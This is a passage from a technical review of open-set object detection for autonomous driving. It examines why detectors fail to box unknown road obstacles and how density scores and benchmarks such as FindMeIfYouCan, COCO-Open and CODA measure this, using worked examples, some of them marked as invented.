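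For 32.7% of these objects, no query produced a box that overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. The other 67.3% all received a known class, because this version of the detector had no other labels. It labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases. The trace applied no confidence threshold, so it does not show how many of these labels a detector in a vehicle would have kept.

Zhang and colleagues then added an output called "not known", which covered both background and unknown objects. Almost all the wrong labels disappeared, but the detector still reported only 0.52% of the unknown objects. It lost 61.1% of them at the last step, where it keeps the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image. The median "not known" probability was 0.84 for background and only 0.69 for unknown objects, presumably because a zebra looks somewhat like a horse, while a patch of sky looks like none of the known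 classes. Ranking by this probability therefore filled the top 100 with background. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the ranking, the detector recovered 37.6% of the unknown objects from the same boxes. The experiment used everyday photographs and an unusual ranking method, but it shows how a detector can locate most unknown objects and report almost none.

RT-DETR and many other newer query-based detectors choose their starting points by class score, so they can also lose an object early. Zhao and colleagues train RT-DETR's class scores to agree with how well each box fits, so that a confident but badly placed candidate does not take up a query. This probably helps little with a mattress, because its class scores are low even when its box fits well.

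In *Decoupled PROB*, Tsuchiya, Inoue and Yasui (2025) modified PROB, a query-based detector designed to find unknown objects, by replacing its queries' learned starting points with the image positions that had the highest class scores. Unknown recall fell from 19.4% to 14.5%, while average precision on known classes rose slightly, from 59.5 to 59.9. Plots of the starting points explain the drop in recall. The selected points clustered around known objects, while the learned ones had spread evenly over the image and so also covered unknown objects.

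The fixed number of query slots also limits how many objects the detector can find. Carion and colleagues found that DETR began to miss objects once an image contained more than about 50 of the same class, which they think is partly because such images are unusual. Few street scenes are that crowded, so the choice of starting points probably matters more than the number of slots.

The loss inside a transformer may also be gradual. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) reconstructed images from DETR's internal features at successive stages. A bicycle and some potted plants that DETR failed to detect gradually faded from the reconstructions. Both are known classes, and a reconstruction may omit details that the features still contain. If an unknown object such as a mattress fades in the same way, the chance of finding it in the features will depend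 on which stage a program reads.

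## What a density score on detected boxes can and cannot report

A density score uses only the features of boxes that survive every filter, which are a small part of what the detector computes. It can be very accurate on those boxes, and researchers have recently made it much better.

### Computing the score

The usual version comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, who designed it for image classifiers. For a detector, as Montoya and colleagues set it out, the computation has four steps:

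1. Run the finished detector on its training images. For every detected box, save the class it received and the feature vector z from which the classifier computed its scores.
2. Average the vectors of each known class c to get a class mean μ_c. Then compute one covariance matrix S for all classes together, which records how widely the vectors spread around their own class mean in each direction.
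3. For a new box with features z, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest: d²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c).
4. Choose a threshold that 95% of boxes from the known classes stay below. Flag any box above it as unknown.

This threshold is separate from the detector's confidence threshold, which has already decided whether there is a box to check.

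Suppose each feature vector had only two numbers, instead of the usual thousand or so, and the detector had only two classes, car and pedestrian. The car mean is (6, 2) and the pedestrian mean is (0, 6). Both classes have a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, and the two numbers vary independently. The squared distance to the car mean is ((z₁ − 6)/2)² + ((z₂ − 2)/0.5)². If the features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, this squared distance is below 5.99 for 95% of cars.

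| Box labelled "car" (invented) | Features | Squared distance to car | Squared distance to pedestrian | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a real car | (9, 2.5) | 3.25 | 69.25 | no |
| a mattress | (6, 4) | 16 | 25 | yes |

In Euclidean distance, the mattress is closer to the car mean than the real car is, at 2.0 against 3.0. But it deviates in a direction in which cars hardly vary, and S⁻¹ gives such deviations more weight. A classifier choosing only between the car and pedestrian distributions, with both classes equally common, would give the mattress a 98.9% probability of being a car, because it fits "pedestrian" far worse than it fits "car". The Mahalanobis distance measures how bad the fit is, which the class probabilities leave out.

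*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU, 2021), one of two common variants, sums weighted densities over all classes instead of using only the nearest class. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the features, with density q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, S_c), where π_c is the share of training boxes in class c, and measures unfamiliarity as −ln q(z). In the example, with equal class shares, the real car scores 4.2 and the mattress 10.5. The original method also constrains the network during training so that different inputs keep different features, a constraint that ordinary detectors lack.

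*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a method that assumes no particular distribution. The method scales every feature vector to length 1, stores the training vectors, and measures the distance from a new vector to the k-th nearest stored one. A box counts as unknown when this distance is large.

### When the distance works badly

Real features can be far from Gaussian. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, examined image classifiers on which the Mahalanobis score did poorly. With one classifier, the score accepted 58.2% of unfamiliar test images as known, compared with 31.3% for another classifier that was slightly less accurate at classifying images. The first classifier's feature vectors varied in length much more than a Gaussian allows. Short vectors got small distances whether or not the image was familiar, so images of a single colour were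 often accepted as known. A grey tarpaulin on the road might be accepted for the same reason. Müller and Hein scaled all vectors to length 1 before computing the distance, which improved the score consistently across 44 classifiers.

The standard test for detectors comes from *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022). It counts every box detected on ordinary test images as known. It then runs the same detector on COCO and OpenImages photographs that should contain no known class, and counts every box there as unknown. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known box is scored as more typical than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50% is no better than guessing. With COCO as the source of unknown images, the Mahalanobis score reached 84.9% for Faster R-CNN trained on BDD-100K, but only 59.3% for the same design trained on PASCAL VOC.

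### PLUM, a density score at its best

In November 2026, Donghoon Lee and colleagues showed that this weakness depends largely on two choices that engineers can change without retraining the detector. Their score, PLUM, keeps the Mahalanobis distance but takes features from an earlier layer and compares each box only with similar boxes.

The layers after the backbone exist only to find and classify the known classes, so training gives them no reason to preserve information about anything else. PLUM therefore uses the last stage of the backbone. It takes the part of the feature grid inside the box, averages it into one vector of 2,048 numbers, and scales that vector to length 1. Lee and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other layers of Faster R-CNN. The figures are AUROC in per cent, averaged over COCO and OpenImages:

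| Features taken from | BDD-100K | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| first of four backbone stages | 89.6 | 86.8 |
| second backbone stage | 92.3 | 88.4 |
| third backbone stage | 94.9 | 89.7 |
| last backbone stage (PLUM) | 96.3 | 93.0 |
| feature pyramid | not measured | 82.3 |
| first layer of the second stage | 88.2 | 60.2 |
| the classifier's input | 86.6 | 65.0 |
| class scores | 84.1 | 76.9 |

The usual density score takes its features from the classifier's input, but on PASCAL VOC, most of the separation between known and unknown boxes disappears between the backbone and that input. The score can therefore fail on a box even though the necessary information was present a few layers earlier. Taking features from the backbone also helps with YOLOv8, which, as Montoya and colleagues point out, has no final feature vector tied to each box.

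The comparison with similar boxes deals with another problem. Small boxes and boxes cut off by the edge of the image have unusual features even when they contain ordinary cars. On BDD-100K, a single threshold that flagged 5% of known boxes overall flagged none in one group and 36.6% in another. PLUM sorts boxes into eight groups, according to four ranges of size and whether the box touches the border. It also corrects for any remaining effect of size within a group. It then ranks the new box among reference boxes of its group, taken from training images that it did not use for the class means:

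rank = (1 + number of reference boxes that look no more typical) / (number of reference boxes + 1)

If 43 of 999 reference boxes look no more typical than the new box, its rank is 44/1,000, or 0.044. With a limit of 0.05, PLUM flags the box. On BDD-100K, this procedure flagged between 2.6% and 5.8% of the known boxes in each group.

PLUM reached an AUROC of 95.1% on BDD-100K with COCO as the source of unknown images and 97.5% with OpenImages. At the threshold that keeps 95% of known boxes, it flagged about 76% of the unknown boxes from COCO and 86% of those from OpenImages. PLUM doesn't change the detector's boxes or accuracy, and it uses features the detector already computes.

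The known boxes in this test come from street scenes and the unknown ones from everyday photographs, so a score could do well by recognising the type of picture rather than the object. To check this, Lee and colleagues scored boxes placed at random on parts of each image without detections. If the score depends only on the object, these boxes should score similarly in both sets, giving an AUROC of 50%. PLUM stayed within 6 points of 50% on BDD-100K.

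The check revealed a problem with an earlier method, SAFE, which had nearly the same error rates as PLUM on the main test. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) trains a small extra network on backbone features to tell clean images from slightly distorted ones. On the random background boxes, its result was more than 43 points away from 50%, so much of its apparent accuracy may come from the images as a whole rather than the objects in them. PLUM's result looks sounder, but it comes from everyday photographs rather than images of debris on asphalt.

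The detector produced 206,339 boxes on the 10,000 validation images of BDD-100K, or about 20 per image, so a 5% false-alarm rate means about one wrongly flagged box in every image. An engineer could lower the rate to 1%, but in this experiment the group of largest boxes away from the border had only 68 reference boxes. The lowest possible rank in that group is 1/69, or 1.4%, so PLUM could never flag a large obstacle away from the border at the 1% limit without more reference images.

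### The share of boxed objects is a ceiling

All these figures describe boxes. What matters for the vehicle is how many obstacles the system flags, and it can flag an obstacle only if the detector has drawn a box on it:

P(object flagged) = P(box exists) × P(flagged, given a box)

The last term is at most 1, so the share of objects flagged cannot exceed the share that receive a box. A better density score raises only the last term.

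Suppose a test contains 200 obstacles of unknown kinds. The detector boxes 50 of them, and the density score flags 95% of those, for an average of 47.5 obstacles. Engineers could then improve either the score or the detector:

| Case (invented) | Boxed | Share of boxed obstacles flagged | Obstacles flagged | Share of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting point | 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 23.8% |
| perfect density score | 50 | 100% | 50 | 25.0% |
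| twice as many boxed | 100 | 95% | 95 | 47.5% |
| twice as many boxed, half of the new ones flagged | 100 | 72.5% | 72.5 | 36.3% |

Perfecting the score would let it flag 2.5 more obstacles, while doubling the number of boxed obstacles would let it flag 47.5 more, or 19 times as many. If the score flags a share f of the boxed obstacles, this ratio is f/(1 − f) regardless of how many the detector boxed at the start, so doubling the boxes gains more whenever f is above one half. For PLUM's 76% on the COCO images, the ratio would be about 3. Even if the newly boxed obstacles were harder to score, flagging only 5% of the 50 in the example would match the gain from perfecting the score.

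These invented numbers are close to a real case. Montoya and colleagues trained RT-DETR on BDD-100K and tested it on COCO photographs with labelled unknown objects. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 99.1%, but the system boxed and marked as unknown only 25.0% of the labelled unknown objects, a share called unknown recall. Another 0.2% of the objects had a box but kept a known class, so a perfect score on the same boxes could have raised unknown recall by only 0.2 percentage points.

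If anything, the example overstates how much a perfect score would help with braking, because the 50 boxed obstacles are already on the planner's list, though with the wrong labels. The other 150 are missing from it. Flagging a boxed obstacle can still matter, for instance when the vehicle would otherwise predict that an obstacle labeled "pedestrian" is about to walk away.

The two terms in the product also affect each other. Montoya and colleagues found that when unknown objects resemble a known class, as zebras resemble horses, detectors box them more often but also mistake them for that class more often. If a detector also boxed objects less like the known classes, the density score might identify those as unknown more easily.

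Montoya and colleagues suggest lowering the confidence threshold to give the density score more candidates, but many of the new boxes would contain only shadows or road surface. The score measures how well a box fits the known classes, so it may also flag bare asphalt, which fits none of them. Even at the normal threshold, only 33% of the boxes that the Mahalanobis score flagged in the RT-DETR test matched a labelled unknown object. Some of the others may cover real objects that nobody labelled, but a flag from a density score is still weak evidence that the box contains an object.

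### An obstacle beside a detected car

A mattress without a box could in principle show up in the density score for the box of a car next to it. Each cell in the last backbone grid depends on a much larger area of the image than the cell covers, so the mattress can alter the features inside the car's box. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that PLUM's features extend beyond the box in this way.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the mattress raises the second feature of the real car from 2.5 to 2.8. The squared distance rises from 3.25 to 4.81, which is still below the threshold. If the feature rises to 3.0, the squared distance becomes 6.25 and the check flags the car's box as unknown, but it doesn't indicate that another object is lying beside the car. The alarm would look the same as the one false alarm per image that the system already produces.

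The test with random background boxes suggests that the effect is usually small. The boxes' surroundings differ entirely between the two sets of images, but PLUM barely separated the two groups of boxes on BDD-100K. In one other test, with PASCAL VOC as training data and OpenImages as the source of unknown images, it separated them somewhat, with an AUROC of 73.5%, so surroundings can affect the score. This evidence is indirect because Lee and colleagues did not place obstacles next to known objects.

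A good density score should also resist influence from an object's surroundings, so that it doesn't flag a car because the shop window behind it is unusual. Lee and colleagues treat this as a requirement. They tested a related one by randomly shifting and resizing the boxes until their average IoU with the original boxes was 0.64, and PLUM's AUROC fell by at most 0.6 points. But a score reveals less about an undetected object near the box as it gets better at isolating the object inside. If the undetected object is alone, such as a mattress in an otherwise empty lane, there is no nearby box whose score it could affect.

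### Training with virtual outliers

Another possible solution is to change the detector's training so that it learns about unfamiliar objects. Du and colleagues do this with virtual outlier synthesis (VOS), which needs no pictures of unknown objects.

During training, VOS keeps the recent feature vectors of each known class and fits Gaussians to them, with a shared covariance as in the Mahalanobis score. It draws 10,000 random vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier. In the two-dimensional example, such a vector would typically have a squared distance of about 19 from the car mean, not far from the mattress's 16. An added loss term then trains the detector to separate these outliers from real known objects. It does so through an energy score computed from the class scores f_k, with learned weights w_k:

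E = −ln Σ_k w_k exp(f_k)

The full training loss is L_cls + L_loc + β L_uncertainty. The first two terms are the usual losses for classes and box positions, and β sets the weight of the new third term. In use, the detector first outputs a box, and VOS then converts that box's energy into a probability that the object is known.

A density score can help when the detector has boxed a mattress as a car. When Du and colleagues tested VOS with BDD-100K and COCO, it raised the AUROC of Faster R-CNN to 86.9%, compared with 77.5% for a plain energy score on an ordinarily trained detector. Accuracy on known classes hardly changed. PLUM has since done better without retraining.

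But a virtual outlier is a list of numbers near the end of the network, with no position in an image, no anchor and no true box. VOS passes it directly to the layer that computes the class scores, so it cannot train the proposal network to recognise that a patch of road contains an object. An anchor on an unlabelled cone still has a target of 0. The distant mattress that ranked 2,350th among the candidates still doesn't reach the classifier. The nearer one does, but VOS adds no rule for outputting a box when the background probability is high.

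Du and colleagues also tried real rejected proposals as outliers in place of the virtual ones. With PASCAL VOC as the training data, the AUROC was 88.7% with virtual outliers, 63.5% with all rejected proposals, and 77.3% with only those that had a high background probability. They attribute the lower scores to the similarity between the features of rejected proposals and those of known objects. Many rejected proposals contain part of a car or a person, so treating them all as unknown makes it harder for the classifier to separate known objects from unknown ones.

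VOS can still have a small indirect effect on which objects get a box. Its added loss term also includes real known objects, and through them it can adjust the backbone that the proposal network shares. Montoya and colleagues compared the published detectors trained on BDD-100K with and without VOS. With VOS, the share of unknown test images without any box fell from 59% to 54% for OpenImages and from 45% to 40% for COCO. Part of this drop may come from the confidence threshold, which engineers choose separately for each detector.

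## Measuring the objects that never receive a box

Most published results for density scores come from a benchmark that cannot record when a detector ignores an unknown object, such as a mattress on the road. To find out how often this happens, researchers had to label and count unknown objects, which raised the question of what counts as an object.

### What the VOS benchmark counts

The benchmark that Du and colleagues built to test VOS counts every detected box on ordinary test images as known and every detected box on its COCO and OpenImages photographs as unknown, whatever the box covers. This makes it easy to run, because it needs no labels for unknown objects. For a detector trained on BDD-100K, it uses 1,880 COCO and 1,761 OpenImages photographs, which Du and colleagues checked by hand for objects of the known classes.

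Suppose the detector draws m boxes on the known images and n boxes on the unknown ones, and a higher score means a more typical box. The two usual measures are then:

AUROC = (pairs in which the known box scores higher than the unknown box) / (m × n)

FPR95 = (unknown boxes that pass the threshold that keeps 95% of known boxes) / n

A lower FPR95 is better. An ignored object adds no box, so it changes nothing in either formula.

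In a hypothetical test with 100 unknown objects, one detector boxes 60 and the score flags 48 of those 60, so FPR95 is 12/60, or 20%. Another detector boxes only ten, and the score flags all ten, so FPR95 is 0%. The benchmark ranks the second detector higher, although it leaves 90 objects without a box.

Du and colleagues acknowledged this limit in an appendix. They wrote that generating boxes for unknown objects was not their focus, and that the number of ignored objects depends heavily on the detector's thresholds.

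Montoya and colleagues checked how much of the benchmark the measures cover. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD-100K produced no box in 59% of the OpenImages photographs. Neither measure counts these photographs, so the published results describe only about 40% of the photographs. With the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, which include animals and furniture, 27% of the OpenImages photographs and 36% of the COCO photographs had no box.

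These are shares of photographs, so they don't give the share of ignored objects. A photograph counts as covered if it has even one box anywhere. In one of the paper's examples, the detector wrongly reports a car and ignores the camels.

The audit also found known classes in the photographs that were supposed to contain only unknown objects. People or parts of people appear in 106 of them, and dining tables in 142. If a detector correctly boxes a person in one of these photographs, the benchmark counts the box as unknown and penalises any score that rates it as typical.

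### Counting objects instead of boxes

Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping photographs and released a cleaned benchmark, FindMeIfYouCan. For detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, they added new photographs and sorted the full set by how closely the objects resemble the known classes. The 2,082 "near" photographs show objects such as zebras, foxes, laptops and beds, which resemble horses, dogs, televisions and sofas. The 2,117 "far" photographs show objects that don't closely resemble any known class. All the photographs were checked by hand.

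For BDD-100K, they removed only photographs with people, which left 1,873 from COCO and 1,695 from OpenImages. They call these "farther" because an image-comparison model rated them less similar to BDD-100K than the other photographs are to PASCAL VOC.

COCO and OpenImages supply labelled boxes for many of the unknown objects, so the benchmark can count what happens to each one. At an IoU of 0.5, a labelled unknown object is either flagged (a box fits it and the score marks that box unknown), mislabelled (a box fits it but keeps a known class) or ignored (no box fits it). With N labelled unknown objects:

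- unknown recall = flagged / N
- normalised open-set error = mislabelled / N
- ignored share = 1 − unknown recall − normalised open-set error
- unknown precision = correct unknown boxes / all boxes marked unknown

Precision is needed because a detector could raise its recall by covering the image with boxes marked unknown. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) limits this by allowing at most 100 boxes per image. The open-set error can also mislead, since a detector that never boxes an unknown object has an error of zero.

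Here are both kinds of measure for the Mahalanobis score on detectors trained on BDD-100K, in per cent. The ignored share is calculated from the paper's recall and error:

| Detector | Photographs | AUROC | Unknown recall | Open-set error | Ignored share | Unknown precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | COCO | 99.1 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 74.8 | 33.0 |
| RT-DETR | OpenImages | 99.7 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 85.1 | 12.4 |
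| Faster R-CNN | COCO | 89.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 94.9 | 21.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | OpenImages | 89.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 95.8 | 11.8 |

RT-DETR has its highest AUROC on the OpenImages photographs, where it puts no box on about 85% of the labelled objects. Faster R-CNN puts no box on about 95% in both sets, so even a perfect density score would flag only about one labelled object in 20.

A method with a higher AUROC can also flag fewer unknown objects. Montoya and colleagues tested a density score called LaRD, which takes features from an intermediate layer, as PLUM does. With an ordinary Faster R-CNN on OpenImages photographs, LaRD had an AUROC of 97.7% and an unknown recall of 3.4%. The VOS detector with its own energy score had an AUROC of 88.1% but flagged 5.6% of the unknown objects, because it boxed more of them.

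Across all the detectors, scores and photographs in the paper, AUROC correlated moderately with unknown recall and open-set error, but not with unknown precision. An engineer can reasonably use AUROC to compare two scores on the same boxes, but not to estimate how many obstacles a vehicle will detect.

The ignored shares are approximate. Recall and error should add up to the same total for every score, since the boxes are the same, but for RT-DETR the total varies between 25% and 29% on COCO and between 15% and 21% on OpenImages. This is probably because the error counts boxes, so two wrong boxes on one object count twice. The Mahalanobis score leaves hardly any wrong labels on RT-DETR's boxes, so its totals should be the most reliable.

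A bigger problem is that the RT-DETR detector had already trained on COCO, with all 80 classes labelled, before Montoya and colleagues trained it further on BDD-100K. It had therefore learned to find many of the objects that count as unknown in the test, so its recall of 25.0% probably overstates how well a detector would find objects that are new to it.

### Resemblance helps an object get a box

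A detector draws a box around an unknown object only if the object scores high enough for some known class. The density check then flags the object only if it looks unlike that class. An overturned caravan may look enough like a truck both to get a box and to pass the density check. A mattress should be easy to tell from a truck, but it may never get a box, in which case the density check doesn't score it.

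The results for Faster R-CNN with GEN, a score based on how evenly the class probabilities are spread, show how strongly resemblance affects the first step. The last two columns are calculated from recall and error:

| Photographs | AUROC | Unknown recall | Open-set error | Objects boxed | Flagged, if boxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO near | 87.4 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 40.4 | 65 |
| COCO far | 84.5 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 19.7 | 56 |
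| COCO farther | 78.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 60 |
| OpenImages near | 82.8 | 16.9 | 15.9 | 32.8 | 52 |
| OpenImages far | 83.7 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 56 |
| OpenImages farther | 79.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 83 |

The share of unknown objects that receive a box falls by a factor of eight from near to farther classes in both collections. AUROC changes by less than ten points, so it does not reflect this drop. In image classification, near classes are usually harder to recognise as unknown. Montoya and colleagues found the opposite for detection, because a detector must locate an object before a score can flag it.

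The evidence that unfamiliar objects are easier to flag once boxed is weaker. Montoya and colleagues point to the falling open-set error, but that error also falls because fewer objects have a box. The flagged share of boxed objects rises steadily on OpenImages but not on COCO. The Mahalanobis score on RT-DETR fits the expected pattern better. It flagged 96% of boxed near objects from COCO and 81% from OpenImages, compared with at least 99% of boxed farther objects in both collections.

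RT-DETR is also an exception to the first pattern. It boxed about 7% of the far COCO objects when trained on PASCAL VOC, but 25% of the farther ones when trained on BDD-100K. Its earlier COCO training may explain this. PASCAL VOC photographs contain many unlabelled objects of other COCO classes, so further training on them would make the detector treat those objects as background. BDD-100K's street scenes contain few COCO objects such as zebras or pizzas, so training on them would suppress those detections less.

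### Everyday photographs, thresholds and missing labels

None of the photographs in these tests was chosen to show an obstacle on a road. A detector trained on street scenes may ignore a bed because it doesn't resemble a vehicle, or because nothing in a bedroom looks like its training images. On the other hand, everyday photographs often show their subject large and in the middle, which helps the detector, while debris in a lane is usually small when there is still time to brake. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so the 75% to 95% in the table may be too high or too low for a detector used on the road.

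The results also depend on the detector's confidence threshold, which Montoya and colleagues suspect is the main bottleneck. Lowering the threshold would not help with objects that never had a proposal, and these may be the majority on the road.

Incomplete labels affect precision and recall differently. If a detector correctly marks an unlabelled object as unknown, the test counts it as a false alarm, so the precision of 12% to 33% is probably too low. Montoya and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC alongside the newer measures, partly because it doesn't need those labels. Recall covers only labelled objects, so it is too high if annotators mostly skipped the difficult ones.

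*Beyond Known Objects* tests this directly. Its dataset, COCO-Open, is a relabelled version of COCO-Mixed, an earlier collection for testing detection of unknown objects. The 80 COCO classes count as known, and every other foreground object counts as unknown. The researchers labelled the images by hand, and a second annotator checked the labels. The number of labelled unknown objects rose from 433 to 1,853, although the number of images fell from 897 to 890. Traffic cones were among the objects missing from the old labels.

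The detectors stayed the same, but their measured unknown recall fell. These figures are averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95:

| Detector | COCO-Mixed labels | COCO-Open labels |
|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR | 17.8% | 13.5% |
| CAT | 15.9% | 9.6% |
| PROB | 46.9% | 37.6% |
| HYP-OW | 48.7% | 37.5% |

The paper's own method, NAN-SPOT, also dropped, from 48.1% to 39.2%. The original annotators had presumably labelled the most conspicuous objects, which are also the easiest to detect. The same bias probably exists in FindMeIfYouCan, whose labels come from COCO and OpenImages. If so, the true shares of ignored objects in its photographs are higher than those in the table.

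### Is "unknown object" well defined?

More labels help only if annotators agree on what to label. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (2022), in *Rectifying Open-set Object Detection*, argue that the usual task doesn't specify this. Earlier studies had used the name open-set object detection for two different tasks, which the paper calls OSOD-I and OSOD-II. The paper introduces a third, OSOD-III:

- In OSOD-I, the detector should find known objects without being distracted by unknown ones.
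- In OSOD-II, it should find known objects and also every unknown object, of any kind.
- In OSOD-III, it should find known objects and any unknown objects from the same broader category, or super-class. An app for identifying animals, for instance, should notice an animal species that it has not learned.

Finding the mattress is an OSOD-II task, which Hosoya and colleagues consider ill-posed. Asking for "any object" doesn't specify whether a detector should report a car's tyres, mirrors and headlights as well as the car. Image classification avoids this problem because the classifier only has to label the image it receives. Without a rule for what counts as an object, nobody can say which of a detector's extra boxes are errors, so average precision, which combines precision and recall over all confidence thresholds, has no clear meaning for unknown objects.

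They also criticise two measures that earlier studies used for OSOD-II. Absolute open-set error is the number of boxes that give unknown objects a known class. Wilderness impact divides that number by all known-class detections. Both use a single threshold, and the choice of threshold changes how detectors rank. Neither measures whether a detector finds unknown objects, so a detector that ignores all of them gets a perfect score.

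Hosoya and colleagues therefore recommend OSOD-III, where annotators can list what the detector should find. They tested three existing methods, including VOS, on animals, vehicles, birds and traffic signs. The methods did no better than a simple baseline that marks boxes as unknown when an ordinary detector's class scores are uncertain. Vague definitions therefore don't fully explain the poor results on unknown objects.

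The objection is right about photographs in general, but it has less force on the road, where a vehicle needs to find things it might hit. Li and colleagues used a similar rule to choose objects for CODA, requiring that each object block, or be about to block, a possible path of the vehicle. This rule counts a loose tyre in the lane as a separate obstacle, but not a tyre mounted on a car. Engineers must still judge, for example, how small a branch must be for the vehicle to drive over it, but they can do this by considering damage and braking, without defining "object".

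A super-class restriction could also exclude important obstacles. If the super-classes are vehicles, people and animals, a detector that ignores a mattress still meets the task's requirements.

#### A definition for road images

*Open-set object detection* (Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues, 2024) adapts OSOD-III to roads by allowing many super-classes at once. Its benchmark, OpenImagesRoad, contains 228,153 OpenImages photographs that each show at least one vehicle or street sign, with about 1.1 million labelled objects in total. Within each super-class, a class is known if it is in the more common half and has at least 60 examples. All other classes are unknown, which gives 50 known and 113 unknown classes. The researchers chose to exclude classes for parts of objects, such as clothing, so a tyre does not count as a separate object.

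They also separate two situations that other benchmarks mix. In the "unlabelled" scenario, unknown objects appear in the training images without labels, while in the "unseen" scenario they don't appear at all. OpenImagesRoad uses the unseen scenario and keeps every photograph with an unknown object out of training. This scenario fits a mattress, but not the many cones and bins on real streets that would appear unlabelled in training images.

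Ammar and colleagues tested detectors designed to report unknown objects. On photographs that contain only unknown objects, they measured, in per cent:

| Detector | Unknown recall | Average precision, marked unknown | Average precision, any label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDet | 82.3 | 45.4 | 32.5 |
| OW-DETR | 39.1 | 1.6 | 18.8 |
| OW-DETR++ | 84.7 | 9.0 | 56.4 |

OpenDet and OW-DETR++ have nearly the same recall, but OpenDet's average precision for boxes marked unknown is five times that of OW-DETR++. OW-DETR++ locates objects better but often labels them as a related known class, such as "airplane" for a helicopter. That mistake may be acceptable in a vehicle, which should avoid the object whichever label it gets. OpenDet often outputs two boxes for one object, one marked unknown and one with a known class, which lowers its result in the last column.

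These recall figures are far higher than those from FindMeIfYouCan, but the test is easier in some ways. The detectors had learned 50 classes, and every unknown class shares a super-class with the known ones. On the full test set, where known and unknown objects appear together, OpenDet's average precision for unknown objects fell from 45.4% to 9.3%.

OpenImagesRoad also has a serious gap in its coverage of fallen cargo. To keep out indoor scenes, Ammar and colleagues excluded every photograph with an object from a list of super-classes that includes furniture and home appliances. The benchmark defines unknown objects clearly, but this rule would exclude a street photograph with a labelled sofa or refrigerator in the lane, and these are among the obstacles that a vehicle most needs to find.

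COCO-Open handles ambiguity differently, by removing images in which it was unclear what to label, such as a bowl of soup with pieces of vegetables and meat. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but doesn't settle how to treat ambiguous images.

### Early results from real roads

CODA (2022) remains useful because its obstacles come from real driving footage. Li and colleagues selected its scenes from three driving collections recorded in Germany, Singapore and China. Most of its objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, but it also includes dogs and pushchairs. In the largest collection, about one scene in 1,000 contained an object that met the selection criteria.

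The best detector, RetinaNet trained on BDD-100K, had an average recall of 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on ordinary BDD-100K images. Detectors found familiar kinds of object much more easily, even when those objects looked unusual. Faster R-CNN trained on SODA10M, another driving dataset, found 46.8% of CODA's pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles at an IoU of 0.5, but only 13.0% of all the objects.

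Li and colleagues also tested ORE, an early detector with an output for unknown objects. Its boxes matched 16.4% of all the objects, slightly more than Faster R-CNN's. But it boxed and marked as unknown only 7.6% of the objects from new classes, even though it used extra labelled images to separate unknown objects from background. These detectors are several years old, so the figures are not estimates for current vehicles.

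The share of objects a detector finds depends heavily on the test conditions. Faster R-CNN trained on BDD-100K matched 19.2% of CODA's objects, but in FindMeIfYouCan it matched only about 5% of the labelled unknown objects in COCO photographs. CODA's figure is likely higher because its road scenes were closer to the detector's training images, about a tenth of its objects belong to common classes, and its test probably accepted boxes with lower confidence. However, another detector had already missed most of CODA's objects, which would lower the figure.

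Whether an object counts as ignored depends on the IoU threshold. On the CODA scenes from the German collection, where Li and colleagues did not filter objects with another detector, Faster R-CNN matched 8.3% of the large objects at an IoU of 0.5 and 28.8% when they lowered the threshold to 0.3. Some of the extra matches may be boxes on neighbouring objects. Others are probably loose or partial boxes on the obstacle itself, which could be enough to make a vehicle slow down.

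## Scoring the regions that a trained detector has rejected

Retraining a detector is expensive, and a team that has already tested one for road use may not want to change its weights. A separate program can find some ignored objects without retraining, such as the mattress at 25 metres in the earlier example, by scoring the boxes that the detector computed and then rejected. It can't find the mattress at 70 metres, because the detector never produced a proposal for it.

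### Lowering the confidence threshold

The nearer mattress scored 0.08 for car. With a threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.3, the detector would output it as a car, and its box could then be given a density score. In Miller and colleagues' terms, a lower threshold recovers objects lost to background classification, but not those lost in the proposal process or by the regressor.

A patch of bare asphalt can also score 0.08. *DualMem* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how many background boxes a lower threshold would let in, though for an objectness threshold. Raising that threshold to 0.60 in PROB, a detector trained to mark unknown objects, removed 1.5 background boxes per image, but also 13.7% of the correct unknown boxes, or about 0.2 per image. Lowering it again would therefore add seven or eight background boxes for every correct box recovered.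 Some of those background boxes may cover real objects that nobody labelled. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) describes the same trade-off in another detector and sets the objectness threshold at 0.69, because low values produced large numbers of false detections.

A threshold that works in good weather may also fail in bad weather. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) ran a traffic-sign detector with a threshold of 0.5. It missed 25% of the signs in ordinary images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To bring the miss rate in rain or fog back to about 25%, they would have had to accept every proposal. These signs all belonged to known classes, and unknown objects get lower scores even in good weather.

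### Why a low density does not mean an unknown object

A density score doesn't depend on the confidence threshold, so it is tempting to run it on every region. But road, sky and foliage are also far from every known class. Here is the two-dimensional example again, with invented features for two background regions:

| Region | Features | Squared distance to the nearest class | Above the limit of 5.99? |
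|---|---|---|---|
| a real car | (9, 2.5) | 3.25 | no |
| a mattress | (6, 4) | 16 | yes |
| foliage | (−2, 1) | 20 | yes |
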